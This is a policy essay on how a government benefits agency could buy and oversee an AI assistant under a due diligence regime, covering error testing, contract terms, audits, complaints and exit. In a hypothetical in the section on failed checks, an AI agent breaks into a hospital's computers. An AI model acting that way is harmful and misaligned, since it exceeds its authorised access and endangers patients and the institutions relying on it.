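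## How would a purchase run under a due diligence regime?

Suppose the benefits agency, which is in an EU country and handles 400,000 files a year, could start again before choosing an integrator. No government is known to have bought a frontier AI model through a complete due diligence process, so this example combines steps that governments already take with published proposals and some invented details. In the table, the invented details are called illustrations, and published proposals include optional contract templates.

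| Step | Closest precedent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks and consult the people affected | Canada's impact assessments; the UN human rights office's 2026 study | Existing practice for the assessment, published proposal for the consultation |
| Set minimum evidence for bidders | Vendor fact sheets proposed for US states | Published proposal; the list of documents is an illustration |
| Score the bids | Ordinary scoring of price and quality | Existing practice; the criteria and weights are illustrations |
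| Agree terms on model changes, incidents and suspension | The GSA clause | Existing practice; the wider incident duty is an illustration |
| Agree access for an assessor | The EU's model clauses | Published proposal |
| Bind the developer | The GSA clause, for companies that handle government data | Existing practice in part; the developer's letter is an illustration |
| Monitor the assistant | Logs under the EU's model clauses | Published proposal; the weekly sample is an illustration |
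| Handle claimants' complaints | Canada's rules on explanation and challenge | Existing practice; the search for similar cases is an illustration |
| Reassess after an update | The GSA clause and the EU's model clauses | Existing practice for early access, published proposal for a new assessment |

### Risk assessment and consultation

The agency's staff first decide what the assistant should do and whom it could harm. The UN human rights office wants states to involve affected communities, civil society and technical experts in such assessments, according to CADE. The agency consults claimants with irregular earnings, disability groups, advice centres, and caseworkers and their union before writing the specification, while their answers can still change what it buys. Advisers might explain that people with several part-time jobs send in photographs of payslips and often win appeals because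 someone misread the payslips. The agency then knows to test these files separately.

The agency ranks lost housing payments as the most severe harm, so it decides that no caseworker may stop a payment based on a summary alone. Before testing, it also decides which result would rule out a purchase, because a limit is easier to relax once a favoured bidder has missed it.

Suppose the agency wants to be 95% confident that no more than 1% of summaries are faulty in files with part-time earnings. With 400 test files, a bidder's assistant could make no errors, because one would put the upper bound on its error rate at about 1.2%. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 files would still have about a one in three chance of failing the test. With 1,000 test files, the agency could allow four errors and the same assistant would pass more than 99% of the time, so collecting the extra 600 files would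 protect good bidders as well as claimants.

### Minimum evidence and scoring

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends that US states require a fact sheet from AI vendors before they award or renew a contract. The benefits agency could ask each bidder for:

- the name and version of the model, its developer and the company that hosts it
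- the developer's system card and current safety framework
- an outside assessor's report on that model, including what the assessor did not examine
- the terms on which the developer supplies the integrator.

A bidder that leaves out a required document cannot compete, much as an importer of goods from Xinjiang loses the shipment if it cannot account for their origin. GSA's March draft was weaker. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it would have required contractors to supply information on known biases and other data for impact assessments only when the government requested it.

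The agency publishes its list two months before the tender so that integrators have time to ask their developers. Public buyers and resellers who discussed due diligence with Electronics Watch (2026) also recommended communicating early with the market. If every integrator reports that it cannot get a document, the agency can look for other evidence or drop the riskiest use of the assistant.

Bidders that meet the minimum then compete for points. EU law bars the agency from awarding points for claims it cannot check, so the agency bases most of the quality score on its own tests. Bidder A asks for €700,000 and Bidder B for €1 million.

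| Criterion | Maximum | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the agency's tests | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| Clear explanations for claimants | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Time and tools for testing new versions | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Price | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 81 |

Bidder B wins. If price counted for 70 points and the agency shrank the other criteria in proportion, Bidder A would win by 88 points to about 75. The error limit and the outside assessment belong in the minimum requirements because, if they only earned points, a bidder could make up for a dangerous weakness by charging less.

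### Contract terms

For model changes, the agency can borrow from the final GSA clause, which *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) goes through paragraph by paragraph. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give officials access to the new version alongside the old one. The access should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the old model's retirement, as the developer does here, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available.

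Zava mentions that on 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models. An integrator that took the full five business days to pass this on would leave the agency 54 days. The agency could finish a 30-day test, but it would have little time to find another model if the replacement failed.

A developer may also change a model without changing its name. The GSA clause's seven-day deadline for reporting harmful changes starts when the contractor identifies the change, so an integrator that doesn't check for changes doesn't have to report them. The benefits agency therefore requires the integrator to rerun a fixed set of tests every month. It also wants to hear about serious incidents within 72 hours of the developer discovering them, even if they happened to another customer.

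The agency bases assessor access on the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document rather than an official position. Under these clauses, the agency may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. The agency pays the auditor, so the supplier cannot reward a lenient one. The agency also pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's own costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, says the light version of the clauses lacks these detailed audit terms, so the agency has to choose the high-risk version.

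These audit rights cover the integrator but not the developer of an underlying model. A flow-down clause could extend them to the developer if the integrator had enough influence over it. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, a commentary on GSA's June draft, points out that an AI provider may not even know it is supporting a federal contract.

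The benefits agency therefore asks for a letter from the developer before it awards the contract. In the letter, the developer promises to report incidents, answer safety questions and give an agreed assessor access to its test records. If the winning bidder uses downloadable weights and nobody will sign, the agency has to rely on its own tests and on what the developer has published.

Finally, the agency keeps the right to suspend the assistant at any time, as the US government does under the GSA clause. It also requires the integrator to show before launch that the assistant works on a second developer's model. That costs more, but it lets the agency replace the model without replacing the whole product.

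### Monitoring, complaints and updates

After launch, experienced caseworkers decide a random 1% of files, about 77 a week, without seeing the summaries. Suppose a model update raises the share of faulty summaries from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The weekly sample has about a 79% chance of including at least one of the new faults, but by the end of that week about 150 claimants will have a faulty summary. Preventing this harm requires testing the update before the switch, because monitoring can only limit the damage afterward.

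The agency should test the assistant as its staff use it, with the integrator's instructions and settings. Zava suggests trying this during the pilot. For agents, the GSA clause also requires contractors to provide a summary of the system's steps and the sources it consulted, where the system records them. The summary could show that the assistant never opened a claimant's October payslip. However, the clause describes the record as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

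Claimants need a way to complain without having to understand any of this. The United Nations says existing ways to obtain a remedy are struggling to keep up with the spread of AI. The agency's decision letters therefore mention that an assistant summarised the file and give a telephone number. When someone complains, a different caseworker reviews the original documents within ten working days, and payment continues during the review. The agency should then send a letter explaining the mistake in ordinary language, for example that the assistant counted October's wages twice.

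An optional term in the EU's clauses requires the supplier to help with explanations and lets the buyer share technical information with the person affected. Whenever the agency upholds a complaint, it also searches for other files with the same feature. If one claimant complains about double-counted wages and 60 others have the same error, the agency can correct all 61 decisions, including those of people who may not have known how to complain.

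When the developer announces a new version, the agency runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 files. The total number of errors can stay the same while the harm moves to a different group, for example if each version gets three files wrong but the new version's errors all involve disabled claimants. The EU's clauses require a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but their definition of such a modification excludes changes the supplier planned for in its first assessment. The agency closes this gap by repeating its tests whenever the model version changes.

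### When a check fails

Eight months after launch, the developer refuses to let the agreed assessor see its test records for a new version. It also waited 70 days to report that an agent built on the same model had broken into a hospital's computers.

The commentary on the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies lists three appropriate responses: continuing the relationship while reducing the risk, suspending it temporarily, and ending it as a last resort (OECD Watch, *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 25*). The agency can try a few milder options before it suspends the assistant.

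The agency starts with questions, because there may be an innocent explanation. It asks whether the assessor can read the records in the developer's offices and whether the hospital incident involved the version that the agency uses, and it requests answers within ten working days. An agency that depends on the developer can ask the same questions, but the developer loses little by ignoring them. The integrator may also be reluctant to press a company whose model its product needs.

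If the answers are poor, the agency demands a corrective plan with dates and evidence. To prevent another late report, the developer might name a person responsible for notifying customers and run a practice notification within a month. To resolve the refusal, the two sides might agree on a different assessor. Under the EU's clauses, a supplier is in default if it does not fix the defects within the reasonable period set in the audit report. GSA's June draft similarly required the government to give written notice and a chance to correct a fault before terminating a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring.

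These terms put pressure on the integrator, which may be in default because of a refusal it cannot reverse. An agency with no other supplier will also be tempted to extend the deadline repeatedly. It should use the time to prepare the second model, so the developer has a reason to take the next deadline seriously.

Restricting the assistant's use is often the best next step. The agency could stop it from summarising files with part-time earnings but let it continue answering questions about office hours. It could also refuse to install the new version until the assessor has seen the records. Keeping the old version protects claimants with little disruption, but the developer may retire it. Restricting use reduces the developer's revenue only if the agency pays by usage.

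Suspending the assistant stops the harm from faulty summaries but may harm claimants by delaying their claims. If each summary saves a caseworker ten minutes, the agency would need about 67,000 more working hours a year without the assistant, or at least 37 more full-time caseworkers. An agency that has already cut those jobs can't suspend the assistant without letting claims pile up. The agency should therefore keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims, such as those from people facing eviction, without AI.

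Exit is the last step. The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Responsible Disengagement* lists the three situations in which exit is appropriate under the OECD guidelines: attempts to reduce the harm have failed, the harm is too severe, or reducing it is not feasible. The late report alone probably would not justify leaving if the developer improved its procedures. A continued refusal to show test records is a stronger reason, because without them the agency cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable. If no other developer offers a suitable model, the agency can go back to working without one, which is slow and expensive but rarely impossible for a benefits office.

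### Responsible exit

Leaving a supplier can harm people. The Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance that works on labour rights in supply chains, advises buyers to consider three things before leaving a factory: how much of the supplier's production depends on their orders, whether other buyers are leaving at the same time, and whether workers could find other jobs. If the benefits agency left its supplier, the people most at risk would be claimants who rely on the service.

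According to the guidance, management or commercial teams often make the decision to leave, and human rights staff become involved only during the exit or afterwards. In the agency, the finance department could end the contract in December without knowing that annual benefit renewals arrive in January. The people who run the complaints service should therefore help decide the exit date.

The guidance reproduces a model contract term that requires the party ending an agreement to consider the harm this could cause, work with the other party to reduce it and give reasonable notice. The agency could add that the integrator must keep the old assistant running for a fixed period at the existing price. The agency needs an exit plan even if it never wants to leave. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the US government ordered all federal agencies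 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Even an agency with no complaint about Claude would then have needed a replacement.

When a contract ends, the GSA clause requires contractors to permanently delete government data, including model weights fine-tuned for the government, search indexes and backups, unless they receive different written instructions. This protects claimants' privacy, but a claimant who appeals three months later may need the summary that led to the decision. Before deletion, the agency should obtain the logs and summaries for every decision that someone can still challenge.

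Complaints channels should stay open after the exit, and the buyer should carry out any remedies it has agreed to. The Ethical Trading Initiative suggests about six months of monitoring, or longer if circumstances require. The benefits agency might need a full year, because some mistakes would come to light only when claimants renewed their benefits.

### Joint buying

The Ethical Trading Initiative recommends that before a buyer ends a relationship with a supplier, it ask whether it could gain influence through another organisation or by acting with other buyers. It describes seafood companies that jointly agreed to stop buying tuna caught by long-line fishing, a method associated with forced labour. A single buyer could not have solved the problem at one supplier, because the abuse was common across the industry.

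Benefits agencies could combine in a similar way. If 30 of them used the same developer, they could negotiate one letter, appoint one assessor and share the cost of testing new versions. The developer would find 30 agencies harder to ignore than one small customer. EU procurement law already allows authorities to buy jointly, including with authorities in other member states.

The US government already pools its purchasing power to get lower prices. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved from a flat fee to usage-based pricing under GSA's OneGov programme in September 2026. The government's negotiators could also ask for access to safety records, although a developer that has already cut its price may resist further demands. Usage-based pricing would at least give agencies some financial leverage, because restricting a model's use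 would immediately reduce the developer's revenue.

Joint buying can also spread mistakes. American states often use cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and others adopt the contract. The Federation of American Scientists says this saves time but warns that it can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms. If the 30 agencies relied on one careless assessor, they would all buy an assistant with the same flaw. Each agency should test its own benefit rules and keep the right to suspend the assistant without asking the other 29. A joint contract with two developers would cost more to negotiate but would make it easier to leave either one.

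Public buyers may also find it hard to cooperate. The group that met with Electronics Watch named three obstacles: differences in national law, limited exchange between buyers, and competition between the public bodies that offer framework agreements.

### Objections on cost and capacity

All this work could cost more than the contract is worth. The median contract in a dataset of more than 600 US state AI contracts is worth about $1 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If a thorough assessment of a developer cost $600,000, no sensible agency would pay for it alone, but 30 agencies sharing it would each pay $20,000, or 2% of the median contract. The federation also recommends matching the depth of review to the risk, and cites San José and Colorado as models. Under that approach, a tool that only gives office opening hours would not need an on-site assessment of its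 developer.

Delay can hurt claimants too. If a good assistant would shorten the wait for a first payment from six weeks to four, then during each month spent on due diligence, new claimants wait two weeks longer than they would with the assistant. The agency can partly reduce this harm by starting with low-risk uses while it tests the summaries. It can also test the assistant on live files without showing caseworkers the results. It should not skip the tests to save time, because a faster decision does not help someone whose claim is wrongly rejected.

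Strict evidence requirements may drive away smaller integrators, which have less influence over developers and fewer staff to prepare documents. With fewer bidders, prices may rise and the agency may become more dependent on the winner. The government contractors' association PSC (2026) asked GSA for a phased timetable and lower compliance burdens, and a benefits agency could offer both. A public body could also collect each developer's documents once and share them with all bidders, so that a company with 20 employees would not have to obtain them itself. But if a developer refuses to provide basic evidence to anyone, protecting claimants may justify losing the bidders that depend on that developer.

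The objection about box-ticking has the most evidence. GAO found cases where officials had contractors' certificates on file but had never asked for the plans behind them. The Federation of American Scientists found that 77% of the provisions in thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah were boilerplate, and only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. Adding model clauses could simply produce more boilerplate. Sanchez-Graells warns in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that much more work is needed to avoid botched purchases.

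The best defence against box-ticking is to request fewer documents and use all of them. For each document, the agency should name the official who will read it and the decision it could change. The agency should leave out any question if it can't think of an answer that would stop the purchase. It should also spend more on testing files than on collecting promises, because a bidder can sign a certificate even if its system would fail a hidden test. These steps would not eliminate box-ticking, because an official under pressure to launch can still approve a bad result, but publishing the error limit before the tender would make that harder to hide.

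Many agencies lack people who can question a developer about its training methods. Electronics Watch's participants also reported that staff who prepare tenders and manage contracts know too little about human rights due diligence. However, the agency's caseworkers can discover that an assistant misreads part-time earnings without help from AI researchers, because they know the benefit rules better than the developer does. A central public team could handle questions about model weights and dangerous capabilities, while caseworkers check how the assistant applies the rules.

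Small and poor states have the least leverage over AI developers. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (2026) estimates that public procurement in low- and middle-income countries averages 13% of GDP and totals about $5.4 trillion a year. That figure overstates their influence, because AI products are still a small share of the spending and a country cannot use its road-building budget to get better terms from OpenAI.

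Small states could buy through a regional group, reuse assessments that larger governments have published, or run downloadable models. The Center for Global Development plans to develop tools for buyers over the next year. A state that still cannot obtain evidence about a developer can at least limit how it uses the model, for example by using it to translate leaflets but not to make decisions about benefits.

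### Who should verify, and who pays for mistakes?

Due diligence by each buyer is one way to control the risk. The main alternatives differ in who checks the developer and who suffers if the check is wrong.

| Approach | Who verifies | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence by each buyer | The agency and its assessor | Mainly claimants and the agency, unless the contract shifts the cost |
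| Licensing of developers | A regulator, before sale or training | The public if the regulator approves a dangerous model; developers and their customers if it rejects a safe one |
| One central approval | A central public body or accredited assessor | Every agency that relies on a faulty approval, and the people it serves |
| Liability with insurance | Insurers before harm, courts afterwards | The developer or vendor and its insurer, up to what they can pay |
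| Presumption against purchase | The vendor supplies proof and the agency judges it | The vendor if proof is missing; the public if the agency goes without a useful tool |

Licensing is the strongest option against catastrophic misuse. A regulator could examine a developer's unreleased models and security, which EU procurement conditions would struggle to reach, and refusing a licence would also protect people who never deal with a government customer. The benefits agency would no longer have to judge whether a model could help someone attack a hospital. But licensing would depend on the regulator having enough expertise and independence. If officials approved models mainly to help national companies compete, the agency might rely on a licence that was weak evidence of safety.

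The US government already uses a central approval system, FedRAMP, for cloud security. A cloud company goes through a security assessment, and agencies can reuse the results instead of repeating it. Each agency still decides whether to use the service. A similar system for AI could cover the security of model weights, tests for dangerous capabilities and the developer's incident reporting. Developers would answer one set of questions, and small agencies would get evidence they could not obtain alone.

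FedRAMP also has a familiar weakness, since cloud companies have traditionally hired the accredited firms that assess them. In an AI version, the central body should choose the assessor and pay it a fixed fee from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. Approval would also have to expire when the model changed substantially. The benefits agency would still need to run its own tests, because central approval would not show whether the assistant applied the rules on part-time earnings correctly.

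Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful without requiring a public official to predict every danger. An insurer might demand better security before offering cover, or charge more for a model with a poor record. Liability works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and easy enough to prove. But a claimant may not know that an AI assistant misread her file, and a lawsuit three years later cannot stop an eviction. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the company and its insurer own.

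Governments have also accepted limits on what vendors owe. The GSA clause caps recoverable decommissioning costs at 25% of the order's value. On a $1 million order, the government could recover at most $250,000, even if it ended the contract because the contractor was at fault.

Under a presumption against purchase, a vendor would lose the sale if it could not supply enough evidence. This suits claims that a vendor can prove, such as an error rate on 1,000 known files. It works badly for a claim such as "this model will never contribute to a catastrophe", which no amount of testing could establish. Applied literally, that standard would rule out buying any frontier model. The agency would have to specify what counts as enough proof, for example a recent assessment by someone the developer did not choose, with no unresolved serious findings.

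These approaches can work together. A regulator or central body could examine the developer, the vendor could prove that its product meets the agency's published limits, and liability could pay for some of the remaining mistakes. If the state adopted only one, central approval would probably save the benefits agency the most work, because the agency could concentrate on the 1,000 files that its staff know how to judge.
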